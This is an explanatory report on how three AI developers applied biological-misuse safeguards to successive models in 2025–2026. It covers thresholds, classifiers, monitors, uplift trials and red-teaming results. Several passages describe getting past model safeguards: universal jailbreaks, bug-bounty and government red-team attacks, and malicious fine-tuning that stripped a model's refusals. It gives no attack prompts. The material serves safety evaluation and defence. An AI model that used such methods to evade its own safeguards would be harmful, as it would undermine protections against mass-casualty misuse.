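# How AI companies applied biological misuse safeguards to successive frontier models, 2025–2026

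## What the safeguards are and when they were first switched on

Biological misuse safeguards are measures AI companies take to stop people from using their models to make biological weapons. They range from training a model to refuse certain requests to banning customers and guarding the files that hold the model. Three developers each put stronger safeguards in place within ten weeks in 2025. Anthropic (maker of Claude) did so in May, OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) in July, and Google DeepMind (maker of Gemini) around the start of August. All three described the step as a precaution, and none claimed to have proved that its model was dangerous enough to need the extra protection.

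Most of what the public knows about these safeguards comes from system cards, the documents developers publish with their models to report tests, risks and safeguards. Google calls them model cards.

### The worry

AI companies worry that a model could help a person through the whole of a long and difficult process. Dangerous information was already available in libraries and on websites, but Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) points out that the internet is full of contradictory material and that a web page cannot help when a step goes wrong. A capable model could pick out the reliable information, supply know-how that specialists rarely write down, and answer follow-up questions. Anthropic singles out biology because a virus can spread far beyond its first target, and because cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have lowered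 the material barriers. It considers the scenario unlikely but high-impact, and says its own staff disagree about the size of the risk.

All three companies assume that making such a weapon takes a long time. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months (*AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report*, 2025). OpenAI gives the same time span (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025), and Google expects "many interactions" (*Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, 2025).

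If an attacker has to return to a model dozens of times, the safeguards can miss some harmful answers as long as they prevent reliable, repeated access. Each return also gives the company another chance to notice the attacker. The companies therefore concentrate on universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model past its restrictions that work on most prohibited questions in a field. Anthropic does not try to block isolated facts that anyone can look up.

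The assumption may be wrong. Anthropic concedes that a novice might get a useful plan in one short session and then carry it out alone. It thinks this is less likely, leaves such cases out of its main analysis, and admits that its protection against them is weaker. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges more broadly that its capability assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would build a weapon. Neither company offers evidence that settles whether the assumption is right, and a good part of the case for the safeguards depends on it.

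### The thresholds

Each company has a written policy that ties protections to what a model can do. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorts protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Every Claude model before May 2025 ran under ASL-2, which meant refusal training and defences against opportunistic theft. The next level, ASL-3, requires deployment protections that make a model robust to persistent attempts at misuse and security protections that defend it against most thieves.

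ASL-3 therefore refers to a package of protections, not to a capability. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines the capability that requires these protections as the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic science or engineering background in obtaining, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. (Anthropic later moved to two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, for known and novel chemical and biological weapons.) Under an unusual rule in the policy, which mattered a great deal in May 2025, Anthropic must apply the higher level even to a model that has not crossed the threshold, until the company determines that the model is far enough below it.

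OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classifies a model as High capability in biology and chemistry if it gives novices, meaning anyone with basic relevant training, meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may not release such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A higher level, Critical, covers help to experts with novel threats, among other things.

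Google DeepMind defines Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) as levels of ability at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company mitigates it. The CCL relevant to biological misuse is CBRN Uplift Level 1, which a model reaches if it can help a poorly resourced actor enough to substantially increase the actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event. Google also sets an alert threshold below each CCL. A model that reaches this threshold in testing may be approaching the CCL.

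These three thresholds describe roughly the same person, someone with modest training and no state backing, but they measure the model's help against different baselines. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's safeguards report counts harm beyond what attackers could do with the tools of 2023, and Google compares the model with using no generative AI at all. A model could in principle meet one company's threshold but not another's, so "High" at one company is not exactly equivalent to "CCL reached" at another.

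### The layers of protection

Refusal training changes the model itself by rewarding it for declining dangerous requests. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all help with weaponization and to give only general answers about dual-use research, which can serve both medicine and weapons. It then tested the model on hard prompts from biosafety-relevant PhDs working as red teamers, people who attack a system to test it. The model answered safely 87.9% of the time, compared with 77.9% for the earlier o4-mini. Other layers of safeguards are needed because about 12% of the answers were still unsafe.

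Blocking classifiers and monitors act on the conversation. Anthropic's version, Constitutional Classifiers, uses separate language models to check Claude's inputs and outputs and block prohibited content in real time. To train them, Anthropic sorted possible uses into prohibited, permissible but close to the threat, and clearly permissible, then generated artificial conversations of each kind. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons.

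OpenAI built a two-stage monitor. A fast filter detects conversations about biology and passes them to a slower reasoning model, which determines whether the user may see the answer. In OpenAI's tests, the filter caught 96% of biology content. The reasoning model caught about 84% of the dangerous items in a deliberately difficult set, and roughly a third of what it flagged there was harmless. OpenAI said it would rather block some legitimate work than miss a dangerous exchange. Google gave much less detail. Its model card refers to "model-level and system-level interventions" without making clear whether a separate classifier screened conversations with Gemini.

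Account enforcement acts on the customer, after a conversation has taken place. Because no user is waiting, slower systems can review the conversation and pass suspicious ones to human reviewers. Google's reviewers include CBRN specialists and can disable an account. OpenAI bans users and may report extreme cases to the police. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reports that in June 2025 OpenAI said it needed "near perfection", with people ready to quickly catch whatever the automated systems missed. OpenAI tested its enforcement process by feeding it two days of red-team traffic. Every active red teamer ended up in the high-risk queue, and staff banned them all. That is encouraging, but a patient attacker who spread the questions over several accounts would be harder to catch, and OpenAI lists that tactic among the weaknesses it has to plan for.

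Access controls allow some users looser safeguards, since a vaccine laboratory, for example, may need answers that a classifier blocks. Anthropic vets such organisations by hand and exempts them from certain classifier actions, but still monitors their use. When ChatGPT agent launched, OpenAI was still building its trusted access programme, which was meant to give vetted users detailed answers on dual-use work while continuing to block weaponization.

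The last layer is security for the model weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. The classifiers, monitors and account bans don't apply to a stolen copy run on other computers, and Anthropic notes that fine-tuning, a further round of training, can probably remove refusals too. For ASL-3, Anthropic added more than 100 new controls, including a requirement that a second person approve any access to the weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the secure systems, which helps because the weights are very large files. The standard covers criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not states that target Anthropic specifically. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders; the earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Google said its security already met the level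 set in its framework, which is the second on a scale from the research organisation RAND.

### What carries over to a new model

Of these layers, only refusal training is part of the model itself, so a company has to repeat and retest it for each new model, even if it reuses the written rules and examples. The other layers run outside the model, and a company can reuse them with the next one. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI expected most releases to need few safeguards beyond those already in place for earlier ones.

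Both OpenAI and Anthropic had tried the surrounding layers of safeguards on older models. Anthropic tested its new classifiers on Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did not require them, through a bug bounty that paid outsiders for the flaws they found. OpenAI ran early versions of its system on o3, which it rated below High.

Weaknesses also carry over from one model to the next. The UK government's AI Security Institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards when they were still being used on o3. Over four rounds of testing, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI says it patched all seven.

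Safeguards inherited from an earlier model are not always sufficient for a new one. ChatGPT agent could browse the web and run code, so OpenAI's monitor had to check the agent's exchanges with its tools as well as the user's messages and the final answer. The framework requires a fresh assessment when a change such as fine-tuning or a major new feature means the existing safeguards report no longer applies.

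### The three first activations

Anthropic was the first to switch on its safeguards, for Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It said that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed ASL-3 protections and that it "could not rule out the need". Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on tests that stand in for weapons work, and some outside red teamers told Anthropic that its behaviour was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Anthropic had also resolved, after the Sonnet 3.7 launch, to apply the stronger protections to its next most advanced model whether or not it had shown they were necessary, so that it could get practice with them. It did not apply them to Claude Sonnet 4 because that model's gains were more modest, and it reserved the right to remove them from Opus 4 if further testing put the model below the threshold.

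OpenAI followed on 17 July with ChatGPT agent, which combined web research, a remote browser and a terminal for running code. A month earlier, OpenAI had said that it expected upcoming models to reach High. It treated ChatGPT agent as High, though it said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Earlier models were already "on the cusp", and OpenAI believed that enough gains that looked minor individually could together bring a model to High. Much of the agent's gain came from its tools. SecureBio, a biosecurity group that tested the agent, found it roughly level with o3 on tasks that did not depend on finding and combining sources, and better than o3 on tasks that did.

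Google's model card of 1 August placed Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that works on several lines of reasoning at once, at the alert threshold for CBRN Uplift Level 1. Google wrote "More evaluation needed" on whether the model had reached the critical capability level (CCL) itself. It based its finding largely on the judgment of eight internal and seven external experts that the model gave substantially more help than web searches in some parts of the process. In interim results, outside testers also found errors that only an expert would spot, which would limit the model's value to a novice.

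The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* misreported Google's precaution when it said the model had "crossed a critical threshold in some risk areas". Google had claimed only that the model had triggered an early warning.

### What a system card can and cannot show

A system card is good evidence of what a company decided, when, and on what stated grounds, but weaker evidence that the safeguards work, because the developer chooses the tests, usually grades them, and decides what to publish. OpenAI describes the safeguards part of its card as a public summary of an internal report, Anthropic published its safeguards report with passages removed, and Google withheld its threat models. The companies have a fair reason to withhold details, since full detail would help attackers, but outsiders therefore can't repeat most of the tests.

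Companies often test a slightly different system from the one they release. Google ran its evaluations on a preliminary version of Deep Think. Anthropic's largest red-teaming exercise used earlier classifiers and questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the defences on the first question, four did so on all eight, and each took at least an estimated 33 hours. The results were strong, but Anthropic warned that the classifiers it deployed were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so they might be easier to beat.

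Outside testing helps, though the public mostly learns the results from the company's own document. The research group FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT agent and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some layers of safeguards but not all. Findings like these, and the seven universal attacks, deserve more weight than a company's general assurances because the company had little to gain by publishing them. No card quantifies the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, and Anthropic says nobody can yet do so from solid real-world statistics.

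## How each company decides whether a new model needs the safeguards

None of the three companies had established whether its first protected model was dangerous, so each needed a way to decide about later models without knowing. Anthropic compares new models with Claude Opus 4. OpenAI carried its High designation forward from ChatGPT agent to GPT-5. Google assesses each new frontier model separately, so a later Gemini model can go without the extra protections that an earlier one received.

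### Anthropic's comparison with Opus 4

Since launching Opus 4, Anthropic has required ASL-3 safeguards for every model whose general capabilities are similar to or greater than Opus 4's, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). It compares capabilities using scores on automated tests. It reserves uplift trials, which need human participants and cost much more, for models below its frontier, where it is less obvious whether ASL-2 safeguards are enough.

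An uplift trial compares people who have a model's help with people who have only the internet. In Anthropic's version, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and they did no laboratory work. The control group could search the internet, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biosecurity staff at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

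The control group scored 25%. People using Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%, which Anthropic reports as 2.53 times the control score, and people using Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%, or 1.70 times. (These ratios differ slightly from those calculated from the rounded percentages.) The earlier Sonnet 3.7 had reached 1.53 times. Opus 4 was below the ASL-3 threshold, which Anthropic had set at 2.8 times.

Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 anyway, and the trial's margins of error help to explain why. The control group scored 25%, so a 2.8-fold uplift would mean a score of 70%. That is within the range for Opus 4 (50% to 76%) but above the range for Sonnet 4, which ends at 53%. The trial is therefore consistent with Anthropic's decision that it could rule out the need for ASL-3 with Sonnet 4 but not with Opus 4. Anthropic also had other evidence. Deloitte staff questioned the models for three days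 and concluded that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, though it still made errors that would stop many people from succeeding. All the participants in the Opus 4 group in the trial also had critical failures in their plans.

Anthropic did not repeat the trial or the Deloitte questioning for Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February 2026, and used Opus 4's results instead. This saves the cost of recruiting participants and expert graders for every release. It makes very little difference to the narrow decision about ASL-3, because Opus 4.6 would get the same protections whether its users scored 65% or 95% in the trial.

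The size of the uplift still matters because if a classifier misses some harmful answers, the danger depends on how good those answers are. The uplift measured for Opus 4 is probably smaller than what a stronger model could provide. Without a new trial, Anthropic can't tell whether Opus 4.6 would exceed the 2.8 threshold, or by how much.

The rule also treats general ability as a guide to ability in biology. That is reasonable for general-purpose models, but a model can be better or worse at biology than its general ability suggests. For example, Anthropic deliberately removed some training data to lower dangerous capabilities, and it thinks a sophisticated attacker with the weights could plausibly restore them by fine-tuning. A small model that is unusually good at biology could also score below Opus 4 overall and still deserve a closer look.

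### The models near the line

In the February 2026 list, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 all had ASL-3 protections, while Sonnet 4, Haiku 4.5 and older, weaker models had ASL-2. The mid-priced Sonnet line had moved from ASL-2 to ASL-3 with Sonnet 4.5. On 5 September 2025, Anthropic was still applying its biology classifiers only to the Opus 4 family, and Sonnet 4.5 became the first model outside that family to get them.

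The results below show the gap between the two groups. Anthropic reported the highest score it had for each group, so a column can include scores from several models.

| Test | ASL-3 models | ASL-2 models | ASL-3 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | 2.53× (Opus 4) | 1.70× (Sonnet 4) | 2.8× |
| Long virology task 1 | 0.89 (Sonnet 4.5) | 0.76 (Haiku 4.5) | 0.8 |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.912 (Opus 4.6) | 0.635 (Sonnet 4) | 0.8 |
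| Virology questions with images | 0.483 (Opus 4.6) | 0.397 (Sonnet 3.7) | None; human experts scored 0.221 |

Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's fast, cheap model, is the closest case. On the first virology task, it came within 0.04 of the threshold and beat Sonnet 4, which Anthropic describes as its most capable ASL-2 model. Anthropic published no uplift figure for Haiku 4.5. The table would include one only if it were higher than Sonnet 4's, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic ran the uplift trial and got a lower result or never ran it.

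The placement matters a great deal because an ASL-2 model has no real-time biology classifier and depends mainly on refusal training. Anthropic acknowledges that many publicly known jailbreaks defeat this training in most current models. It justifies leaving a model at ASL-2 by arguing that the model would add little catastrophic risk even if an attacker had full access to it. If that judgment is wrong, few other safeguards would limit misuse.

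Versions of a model that Anthropic or its customers fine-tune take the parent model's designation, and Anthropic presumes that their capabilities are similar. In February 2026, Haiku 4.5 was the most capable model that Anthropic offered for fine-tuning, apart from its government products. Anthropic filters the training data that customers supply and runs automated checks on whether the fine-tuned model still refuses harmful requests, with a few negotiated exceptions.

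### New thresholds, old labels

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Earlier versions tied specified safeguards to capability thresholds, which Anthropic found "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Models clearly approached the thresholds, but Anthropic could not tell from the tests whether they had crossed them. The new version, Version 3, separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry.

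Two of the thresholds in the industry recommendations concern chemical and biological weapons. They are the ones Anthropic later called CB-1 and CB-2:

- **CB-1** covers known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage.
- **CB-2** covers novel weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help stronger groups, such as a moderately funded team with expert support, to obtain and use weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

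CB-1 describes much the same attacker as the old CBRN threshold. The main change in scope is that Anthropic no longer concentrates on radiological and nuclear weapons, because it considers access to materials a bigger obstacle to those than knowledge.

Anthropic said its ASL-3 models "potentially do meet" the threshold for known weapons, though with high uncertainty. It judged that Opus 4.6 did not meet the threshold for novel weapons, although the evidence was mixed. On questions about engineering harmless biological agents, the model scored 0.603, compared with 0.14 for people with PhDs. It also did better than human experts on an analysis test. But in a trial of PhD-level experts working on a difficult virology protocol, the results averaged 5.6 critical failures, and Anthropic had decided that 1.8 or more would be enough to rule out the higher risk. Specialists who questioned the model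 found it useful for speed and breadth but not consistently capable of original ideas. Anthropic added that it had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of help would matter most for novel weapons, so its low estimate of the risk came with "substantial uncertainty".

The industry recommendations also set a higher standard of protection for the higher threshold. For known weapons, a developer should be able to argue strongly that using or stealing the model won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For novel weapons, the argument must also hold for well-funded groups. Anthropic expects this would require security at about the fourth of RAND's levels. In February 2026, Anthropic's classifiers did not cover all the uses that the novel-weapons threshold involves. The company worried that blocking the remaining uses would hold back useful biology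 research, and it widened the blocking starting with Claude Fable 5.

Anthropic kept the ASL labels but narrowed their role. Earlier policies defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 by both broad goals and lists of required controls. Anthropic came to regard the lists as too rigid but kept the goals. The labels still refer to protections, while CB-1 and CB-2 describe what a model can do. Version 3 applies to every Claude model still in service, including those Anthropic released under earlier policies, so an ASL-3 label from May 2025 may not refer to the same list of controls as one from February 2026.

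### OpenAI's High designation after ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made its second decision three weeks after its first, when it released GPT-5. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company treated the model as High for nearly the same precautionary reasons as ChatGPT agent. It also wanted the organisation to be ready for future updates that might raise GPT-5's capabilities further.

GPT-5 might well have launched without the safeguards if OpenAI had required a clear improvement over o3, which it had rated below High. SecureBio, which had also tested ChatGPT agent, found GPT-5's reasoning model about level with o3. o3 still had the top score on OpenAI's own test of unwritten laboratory knowledge, and GPT-5 beat it by one percentage point on a set of troubleshooting questions.

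GPT-5 was a family of models, so OpenAI also had to decide which versions to designate as High. It formally designated the main reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. It also treated the "Pro" setting, which runs the same model with more computation for each answer, as High. OpenAI did not repeat the general safety tests on Pro because it considered the gpt-5-thinking results a good proxy. It ran the biology tests on Pro separately because extra computation can raise scores and the model was already close to the threshold.

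OpenAI also trained the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini under the same biology policy, and its two-stage monitor covered all traffic to the main reasoning model, Pro and mini. OpenAI did not list the even smaller nano version, which it offered to developers, or the fast models that answer most everyday questions among the covered models, so the designation apparently did not extend to them.

OpenAI's argument about readiness would also apply to a version of GPT-5 fine-tuned for coding, since that model starts with GPT-5's knowledge of biology and the coding training doesn't remove it. Carrying the designation forward takes little extra work once the monitors exist, and it keeps a stronger model from being public while the company is still arguing about test scores. But it makes the label less informative, because "High" can describe a model that OpenAI thinks is just short of the threshold or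 one that is well past it.

### The open-weight exception

In the same month as GPT-5, OpenAI released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, without treating them as High. Anyone can download the weights and run the models on their own computers. OpenAI can't monitor these users or ban their accounts, and they can train the refusals away. OpenAI therefore had to assess how dangerous the models would be after someone deliberately modified them to be more harmful.

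OpenAI researchers tried to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make the company's open-weight models by training one for misuse themselves. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the larger of the two models for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero while preserving the model's abilities. They then trained it further in biology and in using the web.

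The training made the model stronger, but in OpenAI's own biology tests it still trailed o3 on every benchmark except one, where it led by one point. It also fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. SecureBio's outside tests were less favourable to OpenAI's case because the altered model performed about as well as o3. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach High even after this training.

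OpenAI's second argument was that gpt-oss added little to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. The maliciously trained version was generally the strongest of the open models, and in SecureBio's tests it scored about three to five points above DeepSeek R1 (a Chinese open-weight model) with browsing. Wallace and colleagues had not trained the other models in the same way, so the comparison probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

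This was a much better test than the usual one for open models, which only measures how often the released version refuses. It also produced findings that OpenAI had no commercial reason to advertise. The model's refusals were easy to remove. Before training gpt-oss, OpenAI had also roughly halved the amount of material from several biology datasets, which made no substantial difference to the model's biology scores.

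The choice of o3 as the baseline is harder to defend. SecureBio found both GPT-5 and the altered gpt-oss roughly comparable with o3, yet OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High and gpt-oss as below High. OpenAI had some grounds for this, since the altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 on most of OpenAI's own tests, and the company was partly preparing for future versions of GPT-5. But outsiders can also keep improving an open model, and OpenAI cannot add safeguards when they do. The precaution was also far easier to take for GPT-5, because the monitors already existed. A High rating for gpt-oss would probably have prevented its release, because OpenAI could not have applied most of the required safeguards.

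OpenAI gave the comparison with other open models more weight for gpt-oss than in earlier releases because it could do so little after release. It can't withdraw the model if its August 2025 judgment turns out to be wrong. But if every developer compares its open model with those already available, the capability of open models can rise a little with each release without any single release looking significant.

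### Google's separate assessments

Google assesses each new frontier model rather than carrying over a designation from the previous one. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) requires an assessment of dangerous capabilities before a model's first public release. Google begins with "early warning" tests. If the model reaches the alert threshold, internal and external experts assess how close it is to the Critical Capability Level (CCL), and Google draws up a response plan. Most plans centre on safeguards, but if Google decides that the model is still far from the CCL and that the risk is acceptable, the plan may consist of changing the alert threshold.

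Google repeats the full assessment for a later version of a model only if the new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and Google believes the change could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. To check, Google looks at the model's origin, size and general test scores, and may run a lighter set of the early warning tests.

A new model can therefore go without the extra protections if it scores below the threshold, even if its predecessor reached it. That is sensible for a smaller or more specialised model, and it spares legitimate users some restrictions, but it makes each decision depend on the quality of that model's tests. Under Anthropic's rule, a model as capable as Opus 4 gets the safeguards without any new finding about biology. Google's rule requires a new decision for every frontier model, and each decision could miss a risk. The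 power to change an alert threshold after a model has reached it is a further concern, although a threshold that every new model passes easily would be useless as a warning.

The April 2026 version also added a lower tier, called a Tracked Capability Level. A model reaches this tier for CBRN if its help to people with low or medium resources creates a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". Google must assess the remaining risk before releasing such a model. For a model at the CCL, it must also produce a safety case, a structured argument that the release is safe enough. In both cases, Google may consider what other companies' public models can do and how well those companies protect them. OpenAI used some of the same reasoning for gpt-oss.

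### Whether anyone confirmed the danger

Nine months after it activated ASL-3, Anthropic still had "significant uncertainty" about the risk that Opus 4 and its more advanced models posed. OpenAI had twice said that it lacked definitive evidence. A sceptic could reasonably complain that the companies introduced precautions while they investigated the risk, and that these became permanent although the companies never settled the question. The complaint is strongest against Anthropic's rule, which compares new models with Opus 4 even though the company never established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

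The companies never promised to confirm that a model was dangerous before applying safeguards. This is reasonable because releasing a dangerous model without them could contribute to a mass-casualty attack, which is worse than inconveniencing scientists with unnecessary safeguards. Doubts about whether Opus 4 needed safeguards also matter less as later models get stronger. If the decision to apply them was too cautious, the error will mostly affect models close to Opus 4's level, since much stronger models may need safeguards anyway.

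Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can't argue convincingly that the risk of biological misuse is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic believes this "zone of ambiguity" has weakened its case for asking governments and other companies to act. The tests can't settle the question because they use harmless tasks in place of the dangerous ones. Nobody knows how skilled a real attacker would be, and experts disagree about how much depends on skills that people learn only through hands-on lab work.

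A laboratory experiment can address that last disagreement. Anthropic ran a small one in 2024, with eight participants and basic procedures, and found no sign that Claude helped. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, so the trial gave little evidence about whether Claude helps. Anthropic then supported a much larger trial.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The organisers gave them goals but no instructions.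 Researchers judged the results without knowing which group each participant was in.

Only four of the 77 people with AI models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). That difference is well within what chance would produce. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. Even that difference was not quite statistically significant by the usual standard, although it was among people who attended nearly all the sessions.

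Because so few people finished, the researchers also pooled the results from all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which allows for anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit. People with AI models also had higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The models were good at step-by-step instructions but often made mistakes on a task that called for specific sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

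These results are the best public evidence against the more alarming readings of the written tests. Opus 4 users scored two and a half times as high as the control group when they had to write a plan, but Hong and colleagues saw no effect that large when they asked people to do the laboratory work. The top of their interval, 2.62, can't be compared with Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, because the interval is for success at laboratory tasks and the threshold is for the quality of a written plan.

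The trial can't show that the safeguards were unnecessary, either. It was too small to rule out a substantial effect on a rare outcome, and even a few more successes would be serious with a weapon that could kill thousands. It also tested only models from mid-2025. Anthropic points out that such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. When Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, Anthropic's strongest model was Opus 4.6, which had not been tested even in the two-day written trial for novices.

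## Anthropic's blocking classifiers from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic uses blocking classifiers to stop people whose jailbreaks get past Claude's refusal training. It first deployed them with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and published a redesign in January 2026, releasing several new models in between. Some of its tests paired the classifiers with an older model than the one they would protect, so the usefulness of those tests depends on how well the results carry over to the newer model.

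### How Anthropic makes a classifier

Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that sets out what the classifier should block and allow. In the chemical-weapons example in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the rules allow explaining high-school chemistry but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. The list of allowed topics is essential because it keeps the classifier from refusing too many harmless requests.

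Next, Anthropic turns the rules into training examples. It uses a version of Claude without refusal training to write questions in every category and answer them. Another model removes any accidental refusals. Anthropic then creates more examples by translating, paraphrasing and rewriting these in the style of known jailbreaks, and has a model invent further attacks. It adds a large pool of harmless questions and answers, which it collects from contractors rather than from customers' conversations.

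Anthropic uses these examples to fine-tune smaller language models. In the original design, one classifier checked the user's message and another checked Claude's answer. At every token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier re-estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system stops the answer partway through. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate users, so Anthropic looks for the threshold that stops the most attacks while keeping refusals of harmless requests under a fixed limit.

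Because the original classifiers read only text and run outside Claude, Anthropic can place them in front of a new model without retraining the model, and can update them without changing Claude when someone finds a jailbreak. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic estimated that it could train a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in another hour or two, though deploying it might take days. Anthropic tested this approach on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming. Training a classifier on variations of the attacks in the first half reduced the success rate of attacks in the second half from 11% to 0.53%. The new classifier also blocked more harmless material, with false alarms on one set of advanced biology questions rising from 17.9% to 21.5%.

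### The original results

Sharma and colleagues' first prototype was very hard to get past, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it unusable as a product. They invited 405 people to attack it and estimate that 183 took an active part, spending around 4,700 hours in total. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for getting answers to ten prohibited questions. None of their 113 reports answered all ten, even counting answers with only half the detail an unguarded model would give. By that standard, nine reports answered more than six questions. No report gave the unguarded model's full detail on more than five.

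A second version was practical enough to deploy. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional classifiers*, the company tested it on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations from real traffic, or about 19 extra refusals. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

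The drop from 86% to 4.4% is a good result, but it comes from automated attacks on a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times, protected by a classifier trained on rules about chemical weapons. The 4.4% figure doesn't show how often biological jailbreaks succeed against a current Claude model.

Critics also questioned Anthropic's decision to set universal jailbreaks as the target. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed because he thought an attack that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues defend the choice with a simple model in which an attacker has to complete N steps and has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each one, about the rate their best red teamer achieved. The chance of getting detailed answers for every step is then 0.6 to the power of N, or about 0.6% for ten steps.

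That calculation treats the steps as independent and equally hard, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. A real attacker may need help with only two or three steps, and at three the same formula gives about 22%. A method that works on one question will also often work on similar ones. Willison's objection therefore applies well to attackers who already know most of what they need, but less to complete novices, whom the classifiers were mainly designed to stop.

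### What Anthropic tested before launching Opus 4

For Opus 4, Anthropic trained classifiers for biology and ran several automated checks before release. The main check used 25 harmful questions written by a biology expert and about 10,000 disguised versions of them, and the classifiers blocked 99.7%. The answers in this test came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not Opus 4. Anthropic also replayed attacks that had extracted substantial detail in its earlier bug bounty. The new classifiers blocked 98.3% of these attacks, compared with 93.1% for the system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming.

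The classifiers blocked all the questions and answers from Anthropic's own weapons-planning trial. They blocked 64.6% of a public question set on knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction and 72.3% of one on virology. Anthropic expected these lower rates because the most dangerous questions had been deliberately left out of both public sets.

Anthropic also tested whether a successful jailbreak would be much use. It divided 24 people with technical backgrounds but no biology experience into three groups of eight and asked them to plan how to acquire a virus. One group had the internet, one had Claude without safeguards, and one had Claude with safeguards plus a tool that applied a working jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, even though Anthropic gave it an extra day because of technical problems. The group using Claude without safeguards did significantly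 better than both. Because the groups were small and the trial tested only one jailbreak, it is weak evidence about jailbreaks in general, and Anthropic warned against applying the result to all of them.

Anthropic's launch document for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, the *System Card* (2025), reports a much easier test. Anthropic gave the models tens of thousands of plainly prohibited requests, on subjects from cyberattacks to bioweapons, without disguising them. Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.43%. When Anthropic reran the biology prompts with the ASL-3 safeguards on, the safeguards blocked every harmful response, which raised the overall figure to 98.76%. This confirms that the classifiers worked with Opus 4 on simple requests, but it is weak evidence of how they would perform against a determined attacker.

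### The January 2026 redesign

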